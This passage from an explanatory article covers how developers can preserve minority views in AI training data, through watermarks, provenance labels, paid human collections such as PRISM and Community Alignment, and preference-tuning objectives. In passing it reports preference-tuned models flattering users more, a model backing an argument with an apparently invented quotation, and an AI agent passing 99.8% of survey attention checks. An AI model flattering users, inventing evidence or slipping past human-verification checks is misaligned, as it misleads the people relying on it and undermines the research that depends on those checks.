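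Without a key, even confirming that a model has a watermark is difficult. Desyatirikov tested Claude by repeatedly asking it to copy a sentence and finish it with one of four words, to see whether its choice of word shifted with the digits before it. Ten versions of the test found nothing on Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a large shift, but the model had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were unevenly distributed, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. After Anthropic added the watermark to another model, Sonnet 5, the same prompts produced a similar shift in that model, while Haiku 4.5, also listed as marked by then, showed none. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation. An outsider who can generate thousands of responses still can't be certain, and a developer with a single web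 page has much less evidence.

Article 50 also requires visible labels on published AI-generated text, but generally only when the text informs the public on certain topics of public interest, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. No label is required if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Shop pages, travel tips and most personal blogs are also outside the rule. Model text of these kinds is common on the small sites where communities also publish, so a developer can't assume that unlabeled text there is human-written.

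### China's public labels

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* have applied since 1 September 2025. Chatbots and writing tools must put a visible notice at the beginning or end of the text they generate, or at a suitable place in between. Generated files must also have a metadata label that identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. People who publish generated content must declare that it is AI-generated. The rules encourage digital watermarks but don't require them, so they depend less on secret keys than SynthID-Text does.

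Platforms must check what users upload for signs of AI generation. If the metadata contains a label, the platform must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user has declared the content AI-generated, the notice says that it may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

For someone assembling training data, this is more useful than the European system, because a crawler can read a public notice without anyone's permission. The three levels also let a developer remove content with a confirmed label and give suspected content less weight. But text copied from a chat window has no file metadata, and users can ask a provider for output without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, so much depends on their honesty. The "suspected" category also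 brings back the problem of false positives, because a platform that looks for traces of machine writing is using a detector.

### Signed files and certificates of human authorship

The metadata on files increasingly follows C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its provenance records are also called Content Credentials. The program that makes a file computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, adds a statement about who or what made it, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with a public certificate, and if someone has changed the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. Anthropic attaches these records to images and other supported files and offers a free public tool for checking them.

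This solves the access problem but does little for ordinary text, which people copy and paste without the metadata. Even for files, a screenshot or format change can remove the record. Nemecek and colleagues warn that after a file is edited, its signed record and the watermark in its text can also contradict each other.

Dolezal and colleagues doubt that laws requiring text watermarks will be enough, since people can easily get around them, and suggest verifying human origin instead, with something like C2PA. This would give developers positive evidence that a person wrote a text, which a missing watermark can't. However, a signature shows who signed a text and that nobody has altered it since, not how the signer produced it. A camera can sign a photograph as it records the light, but a keyboard can record only keystrokes, which could come from someone retyping a chatbot's essay.

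Certificates of human authorship therefore rest mostly on trust. The Authors Guild, an American association of professional writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. To use the mark, authors sign a licence agreement and declare that a person wrote the text, apart from minor uses of AI such as spell-checking. A false declaration breaches the agreement and risks their reputation, which is a reasonable deterrent for someone who publishes under their own name.

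Certifying human writing with signatures works much less well for people who can't sign. A gay man whose country criminalizes his relationship, or a woman who has left a strict religious community, might write about these experiences only anonymously. Others have no publisher or professional association, or share a phone and have never heard of a signing key. If 60% of the majority's texts had certificates and 10% of a minority's did, a minority that produced 2% of human writing would make up about 0.3% of a corpus restricted to certified text. In the million-document example, even the detector that wrongly flagged 60% of the minority's texts left the minority with 0.8%.

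So a developer should count a certificate in a text's favour but not count a missing one against it. A trusted local group, such as a village association or a support organisation, could also vouch for its members, for example by signing a collection in its own name if it knows who wrote each piece. Developers would then know that people had written the texts, and the authors would have to reveal their names only to the group. Someone in the community would still have to check the contributions and keep the names safe, and small associations seldom have money for that.

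## Paying people for new text: PRISM, Community Alignment and community-run collections

Labels and certificates help a developer recognise existing human text. A developer can also pay people to write more, choosing the writers and topics, though price is the main limit.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to have people write the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. To keep the estimate low, they assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute, with practically no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This is about 0.2 cents a word. Even so, the writing would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. Three of the ten companies they examined would have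 had to spend more than their annual revenue on the writing.

Careful writing costs far more. Kandpal and Raffel note that the 15th edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica cost $32 million before printing, or about 80 cents a word. At the rate above, its 40 million words would have cost about $86,000.

At an assumed price of 10 cents a word, 50 million words would cost $5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Ten trillion words, roughly the amount in Llama 3's pre-training data, would cost $1 trillion. So paid writing can fill gaps or supply post-training data, but it can't replace a pre-training corpus.

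Filling a gap can be cheap. Suppose people have written 200 texts about a community's mourning customs and models have written 1,800. By the formula from the accumulation experiments, a view found in 10% of the human texts would settle at 1.5%. Another 1,600 human texts of 500 words each would cost $80,000 and raise the human share to one half, so the view would settle at 6.8% instead. The 6.8% figure assumes that the new writers hold the view as often as the earlier ones, and that someone keeps paying for human texts as more model text appears. An AI company could easily afford this, but few village associations could.

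### PRISM

Post-training needs much less text than pretraining, and people often contribute by judging a model's answer, which takes less time than writing an essay. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected such judgments for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited them in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two samples of 300 people each roughly matched the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies, which kept the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating.

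Participants first described, in their own words, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. Each then had six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which then gave two answers to rate at every turn.

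The collection has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. Participants earned £9 an hour and spent an average of 70 minutes each, for a total of about £16,000, not including fees and researchers' salaries.

Participants talked about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict mostly when the instructions asked for controversy. Different people preferred different answers to nearly the same message. One group of messages asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

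Kirk and colleagues then examined how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew small panels from the American sample, let each panel pick its favourite model, and calculated how satisfied different groups would be with it. Panels of 100 white people seemed to pick models that suited the population as a whole better than those picked by 100 representative people. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have chosen the white panels, even though their choices left non-white participants worse off.

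PRISM covers many groups but includes few people from each. Everyone took part in English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. A random sample of 300 Americans would include, on average, three members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few to represent the disagreements within that group. There is also about a 5% chance that the sample would include none.

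### Models trained on PRISM

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used these ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one on everyone's ratings together and another that also learned an adjustment for each participant. In September 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, compared both versions with the unmodified model and with a model that received a written description of the participant. They didn't know which model was which.

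| Model | Favourite after one answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with individual adjustment | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The gains are modest on a rating scale of 0 to 100, and much of the improvement came from longer answers. In another model's grading of the conversations, the trained models also flattered users more, behaved more like a friend, and took clear positions slightly less often.

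The individual adjustment added little, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign that people share many preferences. That is plausible for qualities such as helpfulness and tone. But the ratings measure how much people liked a conversation, and a model can please a devout user by agreeing with her without ever expressing her view to anyone else. Testing whether a model reproduces particular minority views would require counting how often it expresses them before and after this training.

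*PRISM-X* also tested a cheaper substitute for participants. GPT-4o played each person, using the profile they had written, and held its own conversations with the four models. On average it ranked the models in the same order as people did, but it picked an individual's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated conversations were also much more alike than the real ones, and GPT-4o avoided subjects that real participants raised, such as abortion and British immigration policy.

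Simulation therefore works best for the average, where protecting minorities is least relevant. A developer with a limited budget could pay for human judgments where simulation is worst. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, gave priority to a chosen group and to individuals whom the simulator represented poorly. With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, their models closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on AI-generated labels and training on human ones. The developer would still need some human answers from every group to find out whom the simulator misrepresents.

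### Community Alignment

In PRISM, participants could only rate answers that models happened to write. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this leaves out. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, such as help with talking to their mother. Some answers reflected religious and traditional values and others secular ones. Another set contrasted self-expression with what sociologists call survival values, which stress economic and physical security.

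People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Their answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of two people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One wants comfort that draws on their faith, while the other wants secular advice. If all the answers are secular, the first person's choice can't show what they wanted.

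When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average, which implies roughly a 4% chance for each answer. When they instead asked the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. At 4% per answer, a person would have to read about 23 independent answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

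To see whether this affects training, the researchers paired the opening messages from PRISM with three different sets of answers. GPT-4o, standing in for human raters, picked the answers that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained a model to prefer those. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won after direct preference optimization, a standard way to train on choices between answers. A result of 50% means training had no effect.

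| Value the training favoured | One model, independent answers | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The PRISM participants came from many countries, but the answers they rated contained so little traditional material that a model could learn only a little about traditional preferences from them. Recruiting more varied people would not have solved this. The test is also limited because the same program chose the training answers and judged the results. In addition, each model learned to favour one value everywhere, but if 10% of users want a traditional answer, a developer has the harder goal of building a model that gives such answers at about the right rate.

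The researchers then built Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A data-labelling company paid the participants $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They chose among four answers at each turn of a short conversation and often explained their choice. Participants wrote the first message in some conversations and used a prepared one in others.

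At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prepared messages, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. But a view held by one person in ten has a 35% chance of being absent from a group of ten randomly chosen judges.

The two collections also record preferences differently, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes. PRISM has a score for every answer, while Community Alignment records only which of the four a person preferred. Someone who found all the answers offensive could give them all low scores in PRISM but would have to choose one in Community Alignment, and a model trained on the choices alone would learn to produce more answers like it.

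### Who could take part

Zhang and colleagues found it hard to recruit a representative group. Participants needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company had to check their explanations. Many people over 55 needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the participants were men. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment for groups that the first had missed, then selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not also balance it by education.

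Nearly all the groups in this subset are within five percentage points of their target share. That margin is reasonable for large groups but means little for small ones. Indigenous people made up 0.3% of the Brazilian participants, about two of 703, and the sample would still have been within the margin if there had been none.

The choice of subjects also limits coverage. A model wrote the prepared messages, and its instructions excluded politics, health and civil rights, among other subjects. Participants could raise these subjects themselves, and their instructions encouraged them to talk about their values. But normally only one person judged the answers to a message that a participant wrote, so there is no record of how people disagree about those answers.

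All the answers in Community Alignment came from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. If asked for diverse answers about inheritance, a model may write a religious one and a secular one. But it won't describe the rule in the village woman's community if it has never encountered that rule, and then nobody can vote for it. In a preliminary study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe a better answer when none of the options suited them, and had them write their own answers to four requests. Writing takes longer than choosing, but it lets in values that the model can't express. Developers who want minority content should make such writing a standard part of paid collections.

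### Collections that communities run

Communities can also collect their own material and decide who may use it. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, gathered recordings for speech recognition through a competition that offered prizes but no wages. In ten days, around 2,500 people read more than 200,000 phrases in Māori, producing over 300 hours of speech.

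Te Hiku looks after the recordings on behalf of the people they came from, without claiming to own them. It decides who may use the data and requires that the benefits return to those people. Its licence is named after kaitiakitanga, the Māori principle of guardianship.

Common Voice, which the Mozilla Foundation started in 2017, has mostly taken the opposite approach. Volunteers in more than 100 languages read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings, and Mozilla has traditionally released the recordings with no restrictions on use. This lets both local start-ups and companies that the community distrusts use them for free.

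Neither arrangement is clearly better for a minority. Open release makes it more likely that widely used products will support the language. Guardianship gives the community something to bargain with, but a large company can get data elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech-recognition model, on 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori that it had gathered from the internet, more than four times as much as Te Hiku had collected in its competition.

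A better argument for local control is that it can improve the quality of the data. Whisper's developers found that most of their roughly 9,000 hours of Welsh-to-English translation data was English speech that a program had misclassified as Welsh, an error a Welsh speaker would have noticed within seconds.

Te Hiku's competition and most of Common Voice had people read sentences that someone else had written. These recordings preserve pronunciation and vocabulary but contain little about what the speakers think. For African Next Voices, teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa used a $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant to record about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, on subjects such as farming and health. Most of the Kenyan recordings are of people speaking spontaneously rather than reading.

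At 120 words a minute, 9,000 hours of speech contain about 65 million words. If the grant covered all the costs, each word cost about 3 cents, a third of the price assumed earlier for writing. Recording also suits customs that people pass on by word of mouth. But permission to use a voice for speech recognition doesn't imply permission to train a chatbot on the speaker's opinions. Anyone collecting moral views should ask for that permission separately, and should let the community keep some customs private.

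### Whether paid writers use chatbots

Paying for text gives people a reason to write it with a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tested this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a specially trained detector that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The test was small and summarising is well suited to chatbots, so the estimate may not hold for all paid writing.

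Veselovsky and other colleagues later ran a larger study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. About 30% of workers used a model when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half.

Opinion surveys have the same problem. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero report that 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used a model to help answer open-ended questions. They also compared model-written answers with human answers from before ChatGPT, and found that the model-written ones were more alike and more positive, particularly on sensitive social questions.

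The damage to a minority view's representation depends on what the chatbots write. If 10% of participants hold a view, chatbots write 30% of the answers, and only 1% of the chatbot answers express the view, it appears in 7.3% of the collection. Halving the use of chatbots raises that share to about 8.7%.

The standard safeguard in paid surveys is an attention check, a question that a careless person will get wrong. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of the attention checks. The study shows that survey fraud using AI is possible, but it doesn't measure how common it is.

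Community Alignment also used attention checks, but its organisers had people read samples of the participants' explanations as well. They removed more than 350 participants who had failed several quality or performance checks. They could also remove people for pasting explanations or on suspicion of using AI tools. Because the auditors judged explanations in English, a Brazilian who writes awkward English could be removed for much the same reason that early detectors flagged essays by English learners.

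Most participants in *PRISM-X* (2026) probably typed their own messages. A model scored the messages for naturalness, giving high marks to informal, terse or imperfect writing. Real participants averaged 7.3 out of 10, and GPT-4o playing the same people averaged 2.3. But this may not hold for longer texts such as a 500-word essay, which is more work to write than to request from a chatbot, while a short message is hardly any more work.

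Changing the task is likely to work better than inspecting the text afterwards. At 10 cents a word, a 500-word essay pays the writer $50 whether it takes two hours or one minute, so paying by the hour removes much of the temptation to use AI. A collector can record keystrokes, which reveal pasted text but not text someone retypes from another screen. An interviewer from the community can instead ask people about their views in person, follow up on what they say, and transcribe the recording.

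People should also be able to answer in the language they know best. Some use a chatbot only because a task demands fluent English, and a ban on AI tools would exclude them without addressing that demand. The village woman could give her account of inheritance in her own language, and a human could translate it.

### When suggestions shape what people write

A text that someone typed by hand can still contain a model's ideas. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a model as they typed.

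With suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans' and lost some of the detail Indian writers would normally include. The suggestions often fit an American author, with pizza as the favourite food and Christmas as the favourite holiday. Indian participants accepted about 25% of the suggestions they saw and Americans 19%, but the Indians had to correct them more often, so they saved less time.

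The effect extends beyond style to opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their texts and in a survey afterwards.

A sentence that a model completed is not fully human-written, even if a person accepted every word. A collector can turn off text suggestions on its own website but not on a participant's phone, though it can at least ask participants whether they used any.

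Influence from past conversations is harder to deal with. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in spoken English after its release, so interviews don't avoid the problem entirely. But someone who picks up a word from a chatbot, or changes their mind about inheritance after discussing it with one, is still the author of what they say, and a collector should record the new view as theirs. However, if millions of people consult the same few models, a population's views could become more uniform even if every text in the collection comes from a person.

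### Publishing synthetic text to stay visible

A small community might generate text instead of paying people to write it, both to save money and to keep up in the race for visibility that Jarvis and colleagues describe. Each community's share of the training data depends on how much the others publish, so a community that publishes little will see its share shrink as everyone else uses AI to write more. It may then decide that synthetic text in its own language is better than hardly any text, and so contaminate its own record.

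They also expect people in poorer communities to adopt AI writing to keep up with productivity elsewhere. If the amount of AI text a community produces depends mainly on its population, while the amount of human text it puts online depends on its wealth, poorer communities will end up with a larger share of AI text. Suppose two communities of equal size each publish 200,000 AI-written pages a year. The richer one also publishes a million human-written pages, and the poorer one 50,000. AI text then makes up 17% of the richer community's new pages and 80% of the poorer one's.

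Counts of web pages don't yet support this prediction. Visokay and colleagues found a smaller share of AI text on non-English pages than on English ones, though their detector was weak in languages other than English.

Publishing synthetic text makes a language more visible but may not do the same for its speakers' values. If the new texts all give the standard account of a custom, unusual versions of it become rarer, as they do when outsiders publish such texts.

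A community can avoid some of the harm by labelling its AI-generated texts and keeping a separate copy of its human-written ones. A labelled translation of a health leaflet does no damage to the record as long as the label survives. Web crawlers often lose such labels, so the separate copy matters more. Members could also correct synthetic texts before publishing them, but if a text needed many corrections, it would be quicker to write a new one.

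### Asking the same people again

The strongest reason to pay for new text is that developers can ask people what they think now, which they can't do with an archive or a filter. In the *PRISM-X* conversations, human participants brought up events too recent for GPT-4o's training data, such as the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, but the simulated participants did not.

Returning to the same people also shows how their views have changed. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions they had written for AI models in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Slightly fewer than half edited their instructions, and most of the edits were small. The wish for personalised guidance rose from 42% to 50%, and was the only theme to become significantly more common. These were preferences about how AI models should behave, and people's moral views may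 change at a different rate.

A repeated survey could also show whether people have abandoned a view or models have merely stopped generating text about it, which web text alone can't show. If the view has fallen from 10% to 2% of the text about a community, surveying 200 randomly chosen members in each of two years would be enough to tell a real fall of that size from chance. At £12 an hour, the rate in *PRISM-X*, paying each round of participants for an hour-long interview would cost £2,400. If about 10% of members still held the view, the developer would know that the web text had become misleading and could give the interviews or older texts more weight.

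Few projects have money for this, because funders usually pay for a collection once. Participants also drop out. Only 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants took part two years later, and if people with unusual views are more likely to leave, the second round will make those views look rarer than they are. Recruiting some new participants in every round would help correct for this. It would also bring in people who were too young to take part the first time, which matters because young people are often the first to change a custom.

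## Training objectives that keep minority answers: from output diversity to group protection

The standard way of post-training a model on people's ratings of its answers favours the majority much more strongly than the raters did, even if people wrote the whole corpus and every rater answered honestly. A developer can reduce this effect by changing the training objective, the quantity that training maximises.

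### How preference tuning narrows answers

In standard preference tuning, a developer first fits a reward model to the ratings. This is a program that gives higher scores to the kinds of answers raters preferred. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one, the objective is

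average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, a model could put all its probability on one top-scoring answer, even if others scored just as high. With the penalty, the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

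π₀(answer) × exp(reward / β).

Suppose the starting model expresses a minority view in 10% of its answers, and those answers have a reward 1 lower than the rest. At β = 1, the view's weight is 0.1 × e⁻¹, or 0.037, against 0.9 for the other answers, so its share falls to 3.9%. At β = 0.5, its share falls to 1.5%. This can happen without hostile raters. Reward models usually assume that the odds of preferring one answer to another are e raised to the reward gap, so a gap of 1 means 73% of raters preferred the majority's answer.

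Developers usually set β much lower, between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They restate the formula in terms of the raters. If a share p of them prefers an answer to its only alternative, the answer's probability after tuning is proportional to

π₀(answer) × p^(1/β).

At β = 0.1, this raises the raters' preference odds to the tenth power. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and 80% of raters prefer one of them, the odds become 4¹⁰ to 1, so the tuned model gives the answer the other 20% prefer about once in a million responses. Something like this may explain one tuned model's near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden.

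The formula describes an ideal end point that real training usually doesn't reach. When Slocum and colleagues tuned a model at β = 0.1 and had it attempt mathematics problems 128 times each, only 30% to 40% of its solutions repeated earlier ones. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from the Community Alignment experiments, generally has no explicit formula for its optimum, which also depends on how often each pair of answers appears in training. The formula still holds for DPO when there are only two possible answers.

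### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues trace the narrowing to the KL penalty, which is cross-entropy minus entropy. Cross-entropy is high when the trained model often gives answers that the starting model would rarely have given. Entropy is high when the trained model spreads its probability over many answers. The penalty's weight, β, multiplies both terms, so a developer who lowers β to let the model move further from the starting model also removes most of the incentive for variety.

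Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each quantity its own coefficient. It maximises

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy,

and the best solution for two answers is proportional to

π₀(answer)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives standard tuning. The table applies the formula, with β fixed at 0.1, to a view that starts at 10% and that 20% of raters prefer.

| α | Share after tuning |
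|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 0.00001% |
| 0.2 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 1.8% |
| 1.0 | 17% |

At α = 1, the view's share is close to the raters' 20%, and the starting model has little effect on it. Slocum and colleagues call this proportional representation, but it is proportional only to the views of the raters. If nobody from a community gave ratings, this objective will reproduce outsiders' opinions of that community's customs.

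They also found that the method worked best between the standard setting and α = 1, possibly because the ratings were noisy. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, HH-RLHF, and much of that disagreement may have been random. If so, raising the preferences to a high power corrects individual mistakes, much as a majority vote would. But the calculation can't distinguish a misclick from an unusual view. A developer could try to separate them by showing some raters the same answers again weeks later, since raters should repeat their real views more often than their mistakes.

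To test chat answers, Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared 16 answers to each of 500 requests. After standard tuning, two sample stories about a doctor were both about a Dr. Amelia with an ailing father. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature to 1.4 added variety but produced strings of non-words. Soft Preference Learning acts on the probability of a whole answer instead of single words, and its answers stayed mostly readable. It gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than standard tuning with a raised temperature in all nine comparisons, and beat every other sampling method in six of them.

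On hard school mathematics problems, the new method produced at least one correct answer in 128 attempts 58% of the time, compared with 49% after standard tuning. On easy problems, however, a single attempt was correct only 24% of the time, compared with 34%. These results come from a very mild setting, α = 0.11, at which, under the formula, the view in the table would still appear in fewer than one in a million answers. Chatbot users usually read one answer to a question, so a developer would have to accept some loss of accuracy for them or use different settings for factual and moral questions.

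In one experiment, the researchers had the models write 32 answers to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz about economic and social views. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from strong disagreement to strong agreement. For a typical statement, the ratings varied more at α = 0.2 than after standard tuning. This is better evidence about values than a count of different words, but the experiment did not compare the answers with what people believe, and a model that agreed and disagreed at random would also have produced widely varying ratings. One answer arguing that class is the main social division relied on a garbled quotation from Frantz Fanon that looks invented. People who hold a minority view gain little if a model expresses it more often but defends it with made-up evidence.

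A developer can also replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) tested several and found that the standard version generally fitted people's preferences best but reduced variety, while others produced more varied answers that fitted those preferences somewhat less well.

### Diverse Preference Optimization

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the standard objective and changed which pairs of answers the model is trained on. For each request, the starting model generates a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. DPO normally trains the model to imitate the best answer and avoid the worst. Diverse Preference Optimization instead trains it to imitate the most unusual of the good answers and avoid the most ordinary of the bad ones.

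A threshold ρ determines which answers count as good or bad. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the program chooses its good example from answers scoring at least 7 and its bad example from those scoring at most 3. The developer also decides what makes an answer unusual, which can be that the model gives it a low probability, that it contains rare words, or that another model rates it as different from the rest.

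In one test, Llama-3.1-8B invented people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The table shows the number of different entries as a percentage of valid outputs. With both tuning methods, the model generated fresh answers throughout training.

| Model | First names | Cities | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| After DPO | 12% | 3% | 11% |
| After Diverse Preference Optimization | 52% | 45% | 65% |

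The top row overstates the untuned model's diversity, because only 46% of that model's outputs were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. Even so, the DPO-tuned model produced fewer different names (about 1,160 in nearly 10,000 valid outputs) than the untuned model (about 1,390 in fewer than half as many). The reward depended only on whether the output had the right format, so no name scored higher than another. By the formula, tuning should have left the balance between names roughly unchanged. Real training can therefore narrow answers even where raters have no preference.

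The researchers also asked models for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, the new method's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. When the model expanded the lists into one-paragraph stories, the gain in distinct words shrank to 15%.

None of these tests measured values. A model could write a hundred accounts of a funeral, each with a different name, village and occupation, in which every family follows the same custom. A program that rewards rare words would count these accounts as diverse. It could also miss a disagreement, since essays for and against a rule of inheritance may use nearly the same vocabulary.

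In principle, the developer could define an answer as unusual if few others in the pool defend the same position. This would require a judge that recognises positions, and the evidence on automatic judges is discouraging. In the five-word test, the number of different words rose by only 2% when Llama-3.1-405B picked the most and least varied answers, compared with 35% when the program picked them by probability. Members of a community could judge the answers instead.

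The method also can't keep a view that is missing from the pool or that the reward model scores too low. If a view appears in one of every 10,000 answers from the starting model, a pool of 100 answers has about a 1% chance of containing it. If raters disliked the view and the reward model therefore gives it 6 out of 10, it never qualifies as a good example at ρ = 30%, however well it is argued.

Lanchantin and colleagues want equally good answers to have similar probabilities, which suits a request for story ideas. But even if they fully succeeded, the model's answers would not reflect how many people hold each view. If there were ten positions on inheritance and the model could defend each equally well, a position held by 1% of people would appear in 10% of answers. This may be desirable when a user asks for the range of opinion, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what most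 families do.

### MaxMin-RLHF

An objective can also protect the people who gave the ratings. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) began by examining how well a single reward model learns a smaller group's preferences. They had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences, varied the size of the groups, and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

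| Larger group to smaller | Correct for larger group | Correct for smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage had already occurred when one group was twice as large as the other. When it was ten times as large, the model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Tuning on such a model pushes answers away from what that group wants.

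MaxMin-RLHF gives each group u its own reward model and maximises

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(π, π₀).

At each step, a program finds the group that the current model serves worst and trains the model towards that group's preferences. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's religion or ethnicity, because the program infers the groups from the ratings. It assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats. In a test with two groups of simulated raters, the program had placed every rater in the right group after four repetitions.

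Chakraborty and colleagues tested the new method on Tulu2-7B with three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged that the smaller groups would prefer the new model's answers to the original model's 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 45% or 46% after ordinary tuning on ratings split ten to one. The larger groups did slightly better too. However, the new method seems to have been trained on ratings split evenly between the groups, so ordinary tuning on even ratings is a fairer comparison. The gain for the second group in each pair is then only two to eight points, which could be noise in a test with 50 questions. The experiment also doesn't show that the program would find a group of one in eleven raters by itself.

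In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary tuning produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. One text can satisfy both groups here, which is often impossible in a moral disagreement. Suppose one group wants the eldest child to inherit everything, another wants equal shares, and each gives a reward of 1 to answers that support its rule and 0 to the others. Without the KL penalty, the MaxMin objective is highest when the model supports each rule half the time, whether the smaller group is 40% of the population or 1%. With ten groups that each want a different rule, each rule gets a tenth of the answers.

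The comparison between groups also has a technical weakness, because ratings reveal only differences in reward. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards would not change its predicted choices, but the group would look better off and could lose all protection. A developer must therefore choose a common zero point, such as each group's average reward under the starting model, and this choice can change which groups are protected.

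### Who decides which groups count

MaxMin-RLHF requires the developer to choose the number of groups in advance. If ten raters out of 1,000 share a distinctive moral view and the program sorts raters into two groups, it will almost certainly put those ten in a group with many raters who don't share their view, and the objective will not protect them separately. Sorting raters into 50 groups might separate the ten from the rest, but many of the other groups would then reflect little more than chance, and each reward model would have fewer ratings to train on.

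The choice of questions also matters, because two communities that disagree about mourning look identical if the raters judge only answers about cooking and grammar.

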